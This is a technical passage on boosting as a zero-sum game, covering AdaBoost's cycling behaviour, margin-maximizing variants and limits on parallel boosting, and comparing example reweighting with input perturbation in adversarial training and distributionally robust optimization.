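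In every round the learner's strategy is a single classifier that is wrong about one example, but the average of its strategies approaches equal weights on the three classifiers, which is optimal. The adversary's weighting also keeps changing. Its average over the three rounds is about (0.41, 0.33, 0.26), and the best classifier has error 0.26 on that average, well below the game's value of 1/3, because the step is large. With $\beta=0.9$ the average is (0.345, 0.333, 0.322). As $T$ grows, the formula for $\beta$ brings it closer to 1, and the average weighting approaches equal weights.

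No-regret bounds apply only to play averaged over rounds. That is enough for boosting, which outputs a vote of all the classifiers, but gradient training of neural networks usually keeps only the latest model, which the bounds don't cover.

### AdaBoost

The fixed factor $\beta$ has two drawbacks. Setting it requires $\gamma$, which people rarely know in advance, and every classifier gets the same vote whether its error is 0.45 or 0.05. AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", removes both. Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduced it a year before their paper on the game. AdaBoost measures the weighted error $\varepsilon_t$ of each new classifier, multiplies the weights of the examples it got right by

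$$\beta_t=\frac{\varepsilon_t}{1-\varepsilon_t},$$

and gives the classifier a vote of $\ln(1/\beta_t)$. An error of 0.4 gives a factor of 2/3 and a vote of 0.41. An error of 0.1 gives a factor of 1/9 and a vote of 2.20, so a more accurate classifier changes the weights more and counts for more in the end.

If $\gamma_t=1/2-\varepsilon_t$ is the edge of the $t$-th classifier, the share of training examples that the final vote gets wrong is at most

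$$\prod_{t=1}^T 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}\;\le\;\exp\Big(-2\sum_{t=1}^T\gamma_t^2\Big).$$

The proof again compares the total weight with the weight of the misclassified examples. The resulting bound is a product of one factor per round, and AdaBoost sets $\beta_t$ to minimize that factor. A classifier with error 0.4 multiplies the bound by 0.98, and one with error 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. The bounds for earlier boosting algorithms depended only on the worst classifier. Freund and Schapire expected this difference to matter in practice, because a weak learner's error tends to rise as the weights move away from the original distribution.

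If every edge is at least $\gamma$, then $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(2\gamma^2)$ rounds are enough for a training error of $\varepsilon$. With equal starting weights, an error below $1/n$ has to be zero, so slightly more than $\ln(n)/(2\gamma^2)$ rounds give a perfect vote. For 1,000 examples and an edge of 0.1, this takes 346 rounds instead of 2,764.

AdaBoost's update also makes the last classifier's error exactly 1/2 on the new weighting, so the weak learner has to return a different one. The examples the classifier got right have total weight $1-\varepsilon_t$ before the update, and multiplying by $\beta_t$ reduces this to $\varepsilon_t$, the same as the weight of its mistakes. Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Boosting as Entropy Projection*, showed that among all weightings with this property, AdaBoost picks the one closest to the old weighting in relative entropy, $\sum_i d_i\ln(d_i/\tilde d_i)$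 for a new weighting $d$ and an old one $\tilde d$. Staying close preserves what earlier rounds achieved and keeps the algorithm from overreacting to noise. They also considered a "totally corrective" version, which makes the error of every earlier classifier 1/2 at once. This isn't always possible. In the three-example game, each classifier's error is the weight of one example, and three weights that add up to 1 cannot all be 1/2.

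A booster that knows $\gamma$ can play better. Schapire (2001), in *Drifting Games*, pictures each example as a chip on a line. The chip moves one step right if the new classifier is correct about the example and one step left otherwise. The booster weights the chips to get as many as possible to the right of zero by the end. The weak learner can choose any moves whose weighted average is at least $2\gamma$ to the right. The optimal weight of a chip depends only on its position and the number of rounds left. In the last round, for instance, the booster should put all the weight on examples that one more vote will decide, whereas AdaBoost would still put its largest weights on examples too far behind to save.

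Schapire's optimal strategy for this game is Freund's earlier boost-by-majority algorithm. After $T$ rounds, the error it guarantees is the chance of getting heads in at most half of $T$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $1/2+\gamma$. With enough examples, no booster that outputs a simple majority vote can guarantee a noticeably lower error in the same number of rounds. Since this error falls roughly like $e^{-2\gamma^2T}$ for small $\gamma$, such a booster needs on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ rounds to reach error $\varepsilon$. AdaBoost achieves the same order without needing $\gamma$ as an input.

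### Does AdaBoost always cycle?

If a perfect vote exists, AdaBoost's weights can never come to rest. After each update the last classifier is at chance, a weak learner that picks the best classifier finds a better one, and that classifier changes the weights again. In the three-example game, the weights go from equal to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), then to (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), and then to (1/5, 3/10, 1/2). Rudin and colleagues proved that they approach a cycle of three weightings, in which the numbers

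$$\frac12,\qquad \frac{\sqrt5-1}{4}\approx0.309,\qquad \frac{3-\sqrt5}{4}\approx0.191$$

rotate among the examples. Each returned classifier has error 0.191, so the latest weighting is always far from the adversary's optimum. But the averages are right for both players. Over a full cycle every example has an average weight of 1/3, and the three classifiers' shares of the vote approach 1/3 each, which gives the best possible minimum margin.

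With $m$ examples and $m$ classifiers that each get one example wrong, Rudin and colleagues found at least $(m-1)!$ stable cycles, or 362,880 for $m=10$. AdaBoost reaches the best margin on all of these, but not on every table. They constructed one with eight examples and eight classifiers where AdaBoost falls into a three-round cycle and ends with a minimum margin of 1/3, although a different vote achieves 3/8. A weak learner that returns good but not always the best classifiers can reduce the margin more, from 1/2 to 1/3 on a table with four examples and five classifiers. In both cases, the vote still classifies every example correctly. Earlier work had shown that AdaBoost reaches at least half of the best margin, and Rätsch and Warmuth improved this guarantee slightly. *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) proves that their bound is tight.

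AdaBoost fell into a cycle on almost every small random table that Rudin and colleagues tried, but on one table its behavior looked chaotic. They ran it on that table from ten slightly different starting points, and the runs took very different courses. One run seemed to settle into a 14-round cycle, but its weights were slowly drifting. After round 9,381, a different classifier became the best choice at one point in the cycle, and the pattern broke down. The run returned to the same cycle only after more than 13,000 rounds.

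Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2012), in *Open Problem*, asked whether AdaBoost's weights always converge to a cycle. Belanich and Ortiz (2012), in *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost*, showed that many of the properties people hoped to derive from cycles hold without them. If ties for the best classifier eventually stop, then the margins, the final classifier, and the average over rounds of almost any function of the weights all converge. On the real data sets they tried, this condition always held, and the weights did not appear to cycle.

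The answer to the question is no. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, proved this with a table of 2,500 examples and eight classifiers, on which AdaBoost starts from equal weights and never approaches a cycle. The table combines two small learning problems, A and B. Four classifiers depend only on A and four only on B, so each round of AdaBoost advances one problem while the other waits. After a while, AdaBoost works in bursts of five rounds on one problem at a time. Each burst brings that problem closer to a repeating pattern, shrinking the remaining distance by a factor of about 0.307 for A and 0.452 for B. The next burst always goes to the problem that is further from the pattern, which keeps the two distances in balance. For this, A has to get a share of

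$$\frac{\ln 0.4515}{\ln 0.3074+\ln 0.4515}\approx0.403$$

of the bursts. Wang proved that the exact value of this share is irrational. In a schedule that eventually repeats, the share would be a ratio of two whole numbers, so the schedule never repeats and the weights never settle into a cycle.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, helped find the construction, and a program checked the finite calculations in exact arithmetic. The result doesn't affect AdaBoost's guarantee on the training examples. The best vote on Wang's table has a minimum margin of 1/5, which corresponds to an edge of 0.1, so AdaBoost's vote classifies every training example correctly after at most 392 rounds. The result also doesn't rule out that the averages converge, but it does show that a general theory of AdaBoost's margins can't be based only on cycles.

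### Aiming at the exact value

A perfect vote requires only that the value of the game be below 1/2. Finding the vote with the largest minimum margin requires solving the game, which several algorithms do.

LPBoost uses linear programming on the part of the table it has seen. In each round it computes the weighting that is hardest for the classifiers collected so far, sends it to the weak learner, and adds the classifier it gets back. In the three-example game, it starts with equal weights and gets classifier 1. It then puts all the weight on example 1 and gets classifier 2. Next it splits the weight equally between examples 1 and 2 and gets classifier 3. The next linear program gives equal weights on all three examples and the game's exact value, 1/3. No other classifier can improve on this, so LPBoost stops.

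LPBoost often works well in practice, but Warmuth gives a case with eight training examples and five classifiers where its extreme weightings waste rounds. The classifiers express degrees of confidence, so an entry can be any number between −1 (surely wrong) and 1 (surely right). After each of the first four rounds, LPBoost puts all the weight on a single example. Three times in a row, the weak learner returns a classifier that is perfect on that example and almost entirely wrong on the other seven. The best minimum margin rises only from −0.98 to −0.92, and becomes positive, at about 0.005, only with the fifth classifier. In larger cases of this kind, the number of rounds can grow in proportion to $n$.

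Warmuth's remedy adds a penalty to the linear program, based on the relative entropy between the new weighting and the initial one. An example's weight is then proportional to $e^{-\eta m}$, where $m$ is its current margin and $\eta$ controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty spreads the weight over many examples, and the algorithm always gets within $\epsilon$ of the best margin in $O(\ln(n)/\epsilon^2)$ rounds.

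Breiman's arc-gv and Rätsch and Warmuth's AdaBoost* keep AdaBoost's simple update and change only the size of the step. Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2006) point out that the pseudocode of arc-gv differs from AdaBoost's in a single line. Let $r_t=1-2\varepsilon_t$ be the weight that the new classifier gets right minus the weight it gets wrong. Both algorithms give the classifier a vote of

$$\ln\frac{1+r_t}{1-r_t}-\ln\frac{1+\rho_t}{1-\rho_t},$$

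where $\rho_t$ is an estimate of the best possible margin. AdaBoost is the case $\rho_t=0$. While AdaBoost leaves the last classifier with equal right and wrong weight, these algorithms leave it with a difference of exactly $\rho_t$. If the weights are already optimal and $\rho_t$ equals the best margin, the best classifier has $r_t=\rho_t$, the vote is zero and the weights stay where they are.

The two algorithms estimate the margin from opposite sides. For arc-gv, $\rho_t$ is the smallest margin of the current vote, which cannot exceed the best possible one. For AdaBoost*, it is the smallest $r_t$ so far minus a chosen precision $\nu$. If the weak learner returns the best classifier, $r_t$ is never below the best possible margin, so this estimate starts too high and comes down. AdaBoost* gets within $\nu$ of the best margin after order $\ln(n)/\nu^2$ rounds. AdaBoost has still remained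 popular, partly because it is easy to program and often comes close to the best margin, and partly because arc-gv's larger margins did not lead to fewer errors on new data.

### Limits on parallel boosting

AdaBoost has to call the weak learner hundreds or thousands of times in sequence, because each weighting depends on the mistakes of the previous classifier. A parallel booster would call the weak learner on many weightings at once to try to finish in fewer rounds. Karbasi and Larsen (2023), in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, proved that using fewer than order $\ln(n)/\gamma$ rounds requires exponentially many calls to the weak learner. This left a gap between their bound and AdaBoost, which uses order $\ln(n)/\gamma^2$ rounds. With $n = 1{,}000$ examples and an edge $\gamma$ of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is 69 rounds and AdaBoost uses 691.

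Karbasi and Larsen also gave an algorithm that makes all its calls to the weak learner in a single round. It essentially trains the weak learner on every weighting concentrated on a few examples, which takes close to the smallest number of calls possible in one round. It still needs order $\ln(n)/\gamma^2$ sequential steps afterwards to combine the classifiers.

*The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (2024) strengthened the lower bound. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the weak learner's classifiers, a measure of how many different labelings they can produce. Any algorithm that uses substantially fewer than $1/\gamma^2$ rounds needs a number of calls exponential in $d$. At about $1/\gamma$ rounds, the number is exponential in $d/\gamma$. With $d=10$ and an edge of 0.1, again ignoring constants, that is $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$ calls. *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (Da Cunha, Høgsgaard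 and Larsen, 2024) then improved both the lower bounds and the algorithms so that they match, up to logarithmic factors, for every number of rounds. This result covers boosting algorithms that need close to the fewest possible training examples.

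## Reweighting examples and moving inputs compared

The boosting algorithms described so far choose their weights in different ways, but none alters an input. Adversarial training alters the inputs and leaves the weight of every example at $1/n$. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) describes these as the two natural ways to change a probability distribution, by changing either how likely each outcome is or the outcomes themselves. The set of distributions an adversary can produce describes its powers completely, so comparing these sets is an exact way to compare the two games.

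### Two sets of distributions

Choosing a model that does well on every distribution in a given set is the subject of distributionally robust optimization. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many newspapers a vendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In the notation for adversarial training, the problem is

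$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$, the ambiguity set, contains the distributions the model has to withstand. In machine learning this set usually surrounds the empirical distribution $P_n$, which gives each of the $n$ training examples weight $1/n$.

The reweighting adversary's ambiguity set is

$$\mathcal{W}(P_n)=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,\delta_{(x_i,y_i)}\;:\;p_i\ge0,\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i=1\Big\},$$

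where $\delta_{(x,y)}$ stands for the distribution with all its weight on the single example $(x,y)$. Capping the weights, as Shalev-Shwartz and Singer do, gives a smaller set. If no weight may exceed $1/(\alpha n)$, the worst expected loss is the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the examples, a quantity known as the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that a capped version of LPBoost minimizes exactly this quantity over mixtures of the classifiers it has collected.

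Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, worked out the exact set for the perturbing adversary. It contains every distribution that one can reach from the original by moving each input a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ and keeping its label. For a training set, this is

$$\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P_n)=\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Q_i\;:\;Q_i\text{ is a distribution on }U(x_i)\times\{y_i\}\Big\}.$$

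Every example keeps its weight of $1/n$. The adversary may divide that weight among several points of the perturbation set $U(x_i)$, which amounts to choosing the perturbation at random. The worst expected loss over this set equals the objective of adversarial training:

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(P_n)}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'\in U(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i).$$

For a finite training set, the proof is short. The expected loss under $Q$ is an average of $n$ terms. The term for example $i$ is an average of losses within $U(x_i)$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest if all its weight sits on the worst point. Randomizing therefore gives the adversary no advantage against a fixed model. For continuous data distributions, selecting a worst point for infinitely many inputs at once raises a technical difficulty that earlier work had left open.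 Meunier and colleagues resolved it for bounded losses that satisfy a mild continuity condition. They also proved that the set is convex and compact, which matters for whether the game has an equilibrium.

Earlier work on adversarial examples used a different set, which limits only the average distance that the adversary moves the data. Meunier and colleagues and *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) both point out that this does not match the usual attack, where the limit applies to each input separately. With 1,000 images and an average budget of $\varepsilon$, an adversary could leave 999 images alone and move the last one by $1000\,\varepsilon$. Kuhn and colleagues show that concentrating the budget in this way can be the adversary's best strategy. For a convex loss whose slope has an upper limit, the worst expected loss is the ordinary loss plus the budget times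 the steepest slope, and the adversary approaches it by moving a smaller and smaller share of the data further and further.

Meunier and colleagues use a cost function to limit how far each input can move. The function assigns zero cost to a move of at most $\varepsilon$ that keeps the label and infinite cost to any other move, so the size of the adversary's budget makes no difference.

### Worst example and average example

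Against a fixed model, the reweighting adversary's best response is to put all the weight on the example with the largest loss. The two objectives are therefore

$$\max_i L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'\in U(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i).$$

Boosting reweights the examples without changing their inputs, so that the learner is trained to do well on the worst example. Adversarial training uses the worst perturbation of each input and minimizes the average loss over the examples.

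Because of this averaging, a learner in adversarial training can ignore an example it can't get right. In a set of 1,000, that example adds at most 0.001 to the robust error. In the boosting game, one mislabeled copy of an input can raise the value to 1/2 and rule out a vote that classifies every example correctly. But an average can also hide failures that fall mostly on one kind of input. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) addresses how the accuracy of adversarially trained models varies across classes, and treats worst-class accuracy as the accuracy under a reweighting that puts all the weight on that class.

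The worst-example objective cannot distinguish between imperfect classifiers if the learner must choose a single deterministic classifier and each mistake counts as 1. One mistake anywhere makes the largest loss 1, so a classifier with one error in a million scores no better than one that is always wrong. The cap is of limited help. Zhai and colleagues show that the CVaR of a deterministic classifier with ordinary error $e$ is $\min\{1,e/\alpha\}$, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error is also the best under any cap.

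Mixing classifiers changes this. In an example from the same paper, a classifier with 90% accuracy has a loss of 1 on the worst 10% of the data, because those are the examples it gets wrong. Take five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at least four of them right on every example. Drawing one at random gives the same average accuracy, but the expected loss on the worst 10% falls to 0.2. A reweighting adversary therefore changes what the learner should do only if the learner can combine classifiers. A perturbing adversary can change which single classifier is best, because two classifiers with the same ordinary error may have very different robust errors.

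### Three points on a line

Three examples lie on a line at $-1$, 0 and 1, with the labels $+$, $-$ and $+$, and each has weight 1/3. The learner has three rules:

- The left rule answers $+$ if $x<-0.9$ and $-$ otherwise, so it is wrong about the example at 1.
- The right rule answers $+$ if $x>0.9$ and $-$ otherwise, so it is wrong about the example at $-1$.
- The constant rule always answers $+$, so it is wrong about the example at 0.

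This is the same mistake matrix as in the earlier case of three examples and three classifiers. The equally weighted vote predicts $+$ outside the interval from $-0.9$ to $0.9$ and $-$ inside it. It classifies all three examples correctly, each with a margin of 1/3.

Suppose the perturbing adversary may move each input by at most $\varepsilon=0.2$. It can move the positive examples to $-0.8$ and $0.8$, or split the negative example's weight equally between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. The reweighting adversary can do neither, because it can only use inputs already in the training set. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give this as the reason sets based on weights alone cannot express robustness to adversarial examples.

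The reweighting adversary can put all the weight on the example at 1 or drop the negative example entirely. The perturbing adversary can do neither, because one third of the weight always stays within 0.2 of each original input and two thirds of the labels stay positive. In *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023) make the general point that moving data cannot shift weight between groups of inputs that lie far apart.

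The table gives the error of four classifiers on the original data and after each adversary's best response. The second vote uses the same rules with the thresholds moved to $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

| Classifier | Original data | Worst weights | Worst moves | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant rule** | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Left rule** | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| **Vote, thresholds ±0.9** | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
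| **Vote, thresholds ±0.5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first vote does better than the constant rule when the adversary reweights examples, but worse when the adversary moves inputs. The vote makes no errors under any weighting, while the constant rule has an error of 1 if all the weight is on the negative example. Moving the two positive examples to $-0.8$ and $0.8$ raises the vote's error to 2/3, but no movement of the inputs can increase the constant rule's error.

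The two votes have the same mistake matrix, weights and margins, so they are identical in the boosting game, but one vote's robust error is 2/3 and the other's is zero. A booster that uses only which rules are right about which training examples therefore has no basis for choosing the vote with the lower robust error.

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the perturbing adversary can also create contradictions. It can move the negative example at 0 and the positive example at 1 to 0.5, where a deterministic classifier must misclassify one of them. The same can happen at $-0.5$. The lowest robust error for a deterministic classifier is then 1/3, which the constant rule achieves. The reweighting adversary can exploit contradictory labels only if the training set already contains them.

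### An adversary that does both

An adversary with both powers chooses the weights and also where each input goes. Its set of distributions is

$$\mathcal{C}_\varepsilon(P_n)=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,Q_i\;:\;p_i\ge0,\ \sum_{i=1}^n p_i=1,\ Q_i\text{ a distribution on }U(x_i)\times\{y_i\}\Big\},$$

and the worst expected loss is the largest loss at any allowed perturbation of any example. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, build a boosting game on this adversary. In their game, the learner looks for the vote with the largest minimum robust margin, which is the smallest margin over all examples and all allowed perturbations. On the line with $\varepsilon=0.2$, this is 1/3 for the vote with thresholds at ±0.5. For the vote with thresholds at ±0.9 it is $-1/3$, because only the constant rule is right about a positive example at 0.8. If the perturbation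 sets contain only the original inputs, the game is ordinary boosting again.

The adversary with both powers is stronger than the perturbing adversary, but its choice is simpler. Suppose each perturbation set has $m$ members. The perturbing adversary picks a member for every example, so it has $m^n$ pure strategies. The adversary with both powers picks one example and one member of its perturbation set, so it has $nm$. With two members per set, that is 6 instead of 8 for three examples, and 200 instead of about $10^{30}$ for 100 examples. The resulting game is the boosting game with a column for every perturbed input instead of every example. If the perturbation sets are infinite, as $\ell_\infty$ balls are, the table has infinitely many columns.

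If a single classifier has zero robust error on the training set, being able to reweight examples does not help the adversary. But if the classifier has even one vulnerable example, the adversary can put all the weight on it and raise the error to 1. Against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, such an adversary would put weight only on the 54.2% of images that the network got wrong under attack.

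A limited budget for reweighting gives objectives between the average and the maximum. Birrell and Ebrahimi divide the adversary's work into two steps, each with a cost: it first changes the weights and then moves the inputs. Suppose that moves within $U(x_i)$ are free, all others are impossible, and the relative entropy between the new weights and equal weights may be at most $r$. Write $\ell_i$ for the largest loss in $U(x_i)$. A formula in Birrell and Shen then gives the worst expected loss as

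$$\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

When the minimum occurs at a positive $\lambda$, the adversary's best weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, the same exponential form as in boosting. With $r=0$, the weights stay equal and the problem is ordinary adversarial training. Putting all the weight on one example requires $r=\ln n$, or about 6.9 for 1,000 examples, and the objective is then the largest loss over all examples and perturbations.

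Suppose three examples have worst losses of 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 1. At $\lambda=1$ the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which raises the expected loss to 1.58 and uses a budget of 0.27. Limiting the budget, or adding a penalty with a similar effect, is also useful in practice. According to *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023), putting all the weight on the example with the largest loss makes training unstable and usually hurts performance on the training distribution.

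Kuhn and colleagues describe another combination, based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance between distributions. The adversary may move every data point by up to $r$ and relocate a share $r$ of the data anywhere. It does best by taking this share from the points with the lowest worst-case losses and putting it where the loss is highest. With 100 points and $r=0.05$, it moves 95 of them by at most 0.05 and the other five to the point in the whole space where the loss is highest. Unlike reweighting or small perturbations, this adversary can use inputs far from any training example.

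### The margin as robustness to changed outputs

Boosting does protect against one kind of perturbation, a change in the outputs of the individual classifiers. Let the members of a vote be functions $h_1,\dots,h_T$ with values between $-1$ and 1, where the sign is the predicted label and the size expresses confidence. With non-negative weights $a_t$ that add up to 1, the vote computes

$$H(x)=\sum_{t=1}^T a_t h_t(x)$$

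and predicts its sign. The margin on an example with label $y$ is then $\rho=yH(x)$, which matches the earlier definition when the members only answer $-1$ or 1. Now suppose that the output of each member changes by some amount $\Delta_t$. The new margin is

$$y\sum_{t=1}^T a_t\big(h_t(x)+\Delta_t\big)\;\ge\;\rho-\sum_{t=1}^T a_t|\Delta_t|\;\ge\;\rho-\max_t|\Delta_t|.$$

If every output changes by less than $\rho$, the margin stays positive and the vote keeps its label.

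If an adversary may change each output by up to $\delta$ in either direction, the bound is exact, and the worst margin is $\rho-\delta$. A learner that maximizes the minimum margin therefore also maximizes the output change that the vote can withstand on every training example. In Shalev-Shwartz and Singer's picture, where the members' outputs are the coordinates of a point, the margin is the $\ell_\infty$ distance from this point to the boundary. The reweighting game thus has the same solution as a perturbation game played on these points instead of on the inputs. The first of the three points in the small case was $(-1,1,1)$, with a margin of 1/3. Subtracting 1/3 from every coordinate gives $(-4/3,2/3,2/3)$, which is on the boundary because its coordinates sum to zero. If the outputs must stay between $-1$ and 1, the vote can tolerate slightly more, since the output of $-1$ cannot fall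 further and the other two would have to fall by 1/2 each to reach the boundary.

Members that output only $-1$ or 1 either keep their output or change it by 2. If the members that change have total weight $w$, the margin falls by at most $2w$, so the vote's label stays the same as long as $w<\rho/2$. In a vote of 1,000 equally weighted classifiers with a margin of 0.2, any 99 of them can change their output without changing the result.

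An attacker usually changes the input rather than the members' outputs, so the vote's robustness depends on how much the outputs change when the input moves. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance its input moves. If every member is $L$-Lipschitz and the vote has margin $\rho$, then moving the input by less than $\rho/L$ changes every output by less than $\rho$, and the vote keeps its label. For example, a margin of 0.3 and $L=2$ give a safe radius of 0.15. If the members have different constants $L_t$, their weighted average $\sum_t a_tL_t$ can replace $L$, so a member with a large constant but little weight has a limited effect on the safe radius.

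Researchers use the same argument for neural networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that, if a network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is known, evaluating it once on any input gives a radius within which its prediction is guaranteed not to change. For a network with a separate score for each label, this radius is the difference between the two highest scores, divided by $L$ and by a factor that depends on the distance measure. The factor is 2 for the $\ell_\infty$ distance, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that no smaller factor works for all $L$-Lipschitz networks. If the network misclassifies an input, it gives the same wrong label throughout the radius.

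A large margin alone does not guarantee a large radius. The function $h(x)=\tanh(kx)$ rises from $-1$ to 1 and is steepest at the boundary $x=0$, where its slope is $k$. An input at $x=0.1$ is 0.1 away from the boundary for every $k$. With $k=1$, its margin and guaranteed radius are both 0.0997. With $k=100$, the margin is almost 1, but the guaranteed radius is only 0.01. A booster that selects for large margins would choose the steeper function, although both functions have the same boundary.

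Most networks built from standard layers have a finite Lipschitz constant, but its value is usually unknown. Brau and colleagues note that multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but one that is typically far too high. For ten layers that can each double a distance, the bound is 1,024, so a margin of 0.5 would guarantee an unchanged prediction only within a radius of less than 0.0005. Useful guarantees require training methods that keep the constant small and the margins large.

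Boosting often uses decision stumps, which compare one feature with a threshold. A stump jumps from $-1$ to 1 at its threshold, so no finite $L$ exists and the argument gives no radius. This is why the two votes on the line can have the same margins but differ greatly in robustness. A stump with its threshold at 0.99 separates a negative example at 0 from a positive one at 1 with the largest possible margin, 1, but moving the positive example from 1 to 0.98 changes the answer.

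A vote of stumps can still be robust, but showing this requires knowing where the thresholds are. If an attacker may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$, only stumps whose threshold lies within $\varepsilon$ of the input's value for that feature can switch sides. The vote keeps its label if these stumps together carry less than half the margin, $\rho/2$, of the voting weight. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, no stump in the vote with thresholds at ±0.5 can switch sides at any of the three examples. In the vote with thresholds at ±0.9, one stump with a third of the weight can switch sides at each positive example, which is more than the bound of one sixth given by a margin of 1/3.

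## Single classifiers, random draws and votes against a perturbing adversary

A learner in the boosting game has to mix classifiers, but adversarial training produces only one network. Whether a single classifier is enough depends on whether the perturbation game has an equilibrium in deterministic strategies, meaning a classifier and an attack such that neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. If such a pair exists, no strategy, including drawing classifiers at random, can guarantee a lower robust error than its classifier does.

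### An adversary that pays for its moves

Suppose inputs are numbers and the two labels are equally common. Positive examples follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and negative examples follow one with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. The best classifier answers $+$ above zero and $-$ below it, and is wrong 15.9% of the time. An adversary with $\varepsilon=0.5$ can shift every positive example 0.5 to the left and every negative example 0.5 to the right. This raises the error to 30.9%, and no other attack on this classifier raises it further. The learner can't reduce this error by changing its classifier, because the shifted distributions have means of 0.5 and −0.5 and the best boundary between them is still zero. So this game does have a deterministic equilibrium.

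In *Randomization matters* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues describe an equilibrium of this kind and call it trivial. It relies on an adversary that moves every input, including those it can't push across the boundary and those the classifier already gets wrong. Real attackers have reasons to avoid pointless changes, such as limited computing power or the risk of detection. Pinot and colleagues therefore define the adversary's payoff as the learner's error minus $\lambda$ times a penalty, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and the penalty is either the share of inputs the adversary moves or the average distance it moves them.

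They prove that with either penalty, no deterministic equilibrium exists, however small $\lambda$ is. In the example, if the adversary is penalized for each input it moves, its best attack on the boundary at zero moves only the positive examples between 0 and 0.5 and the negative examples between −0.5 and 0, because only those can become mistakes. After the attack, every example between 0 and 0.5 is negative and every example between −0.5 and 0 is positive. A learner that knows this can reverse its predictions in these two strips, which lowers the error to 6.7%, less than on the original data. But the reversed classifier has extra boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5. An adversary that adapts to it can raise its error to 50%, so each player always has a reason to change.

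Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never give a perfect defense, because once a classifier has adapted to an attack, a different attack works better. They also conclude that an attack designed without knowing the classifier is always weaker than one tailored to it. This second conclusion does not follow from the lack of an equilibrium alone, since the two values could still be equal if the players can approach their optimal strategies without reaching them.

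Their second theorem is that for any single classifier $h_1$, some random mixture does strictly better against the penalized adversary. The mixture combines $h_1$ with $h_2$, the learner's best response to the best attack on $h_1$, and draws $h_1$ with a probability $\alpha$ greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. An attack that fools only $h_2$ then succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$, which is less than the penalty $\lambda$, so the adversary doesn't use it. In the example with $\lambda=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.9$, the mixture lowers the adversary's payoff from 27.9% to 25.4%. Without the penalty, attacks on $h_2$ become worthwhile, and the same mixture has a robust error of 31.3%, slightly worse than the 30.9% of $h_1$ alone. The benefit of mixing here comes entirely from the penalty, which the usual definition of robust error doesn't include.

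### A fair draw between two classifiers

Meunier and colleagues keep the adversary's moves free and let both players randomize. The learner chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over any given set of classifiers, and the adversary chooses a distribution $Q$ from the set $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$ of everything it can produce by moving inputs. For bounded losses that satisfy a mild continuity condition, they prove that

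$$\inf_\mu\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(h,x,y)\big]=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon}\inf_\mu\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(h,x,y)\big].$$

As in von Neumann's theorem, the order of moves makes no difference. This holds even though the game is infinite, because the expected loss is linear in each player's distribution and the adversary's set is convex and compact. The adversary always has an optimal strategy. The learner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, and can reach it if, for instance, the set of classifiers is finite.

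The theorem leaves open whether a mixture beats the best single classifier. Meunier and colleagues give an example where it does. Half of the data are negative examples at 0, and the other half are positive examples, split equally between −1 and 1. The adversary may move each input by up to 1. The learner has two classifiers with the scores

$$f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12,\qquad f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12,$$

and a positive score means the answer $+$. So $f_1$ answers $+$ only below −1/2, and $f_2$ only above 1/2. Each is wrong about one of the two positive points, which gives an ordinary error of 1/4.

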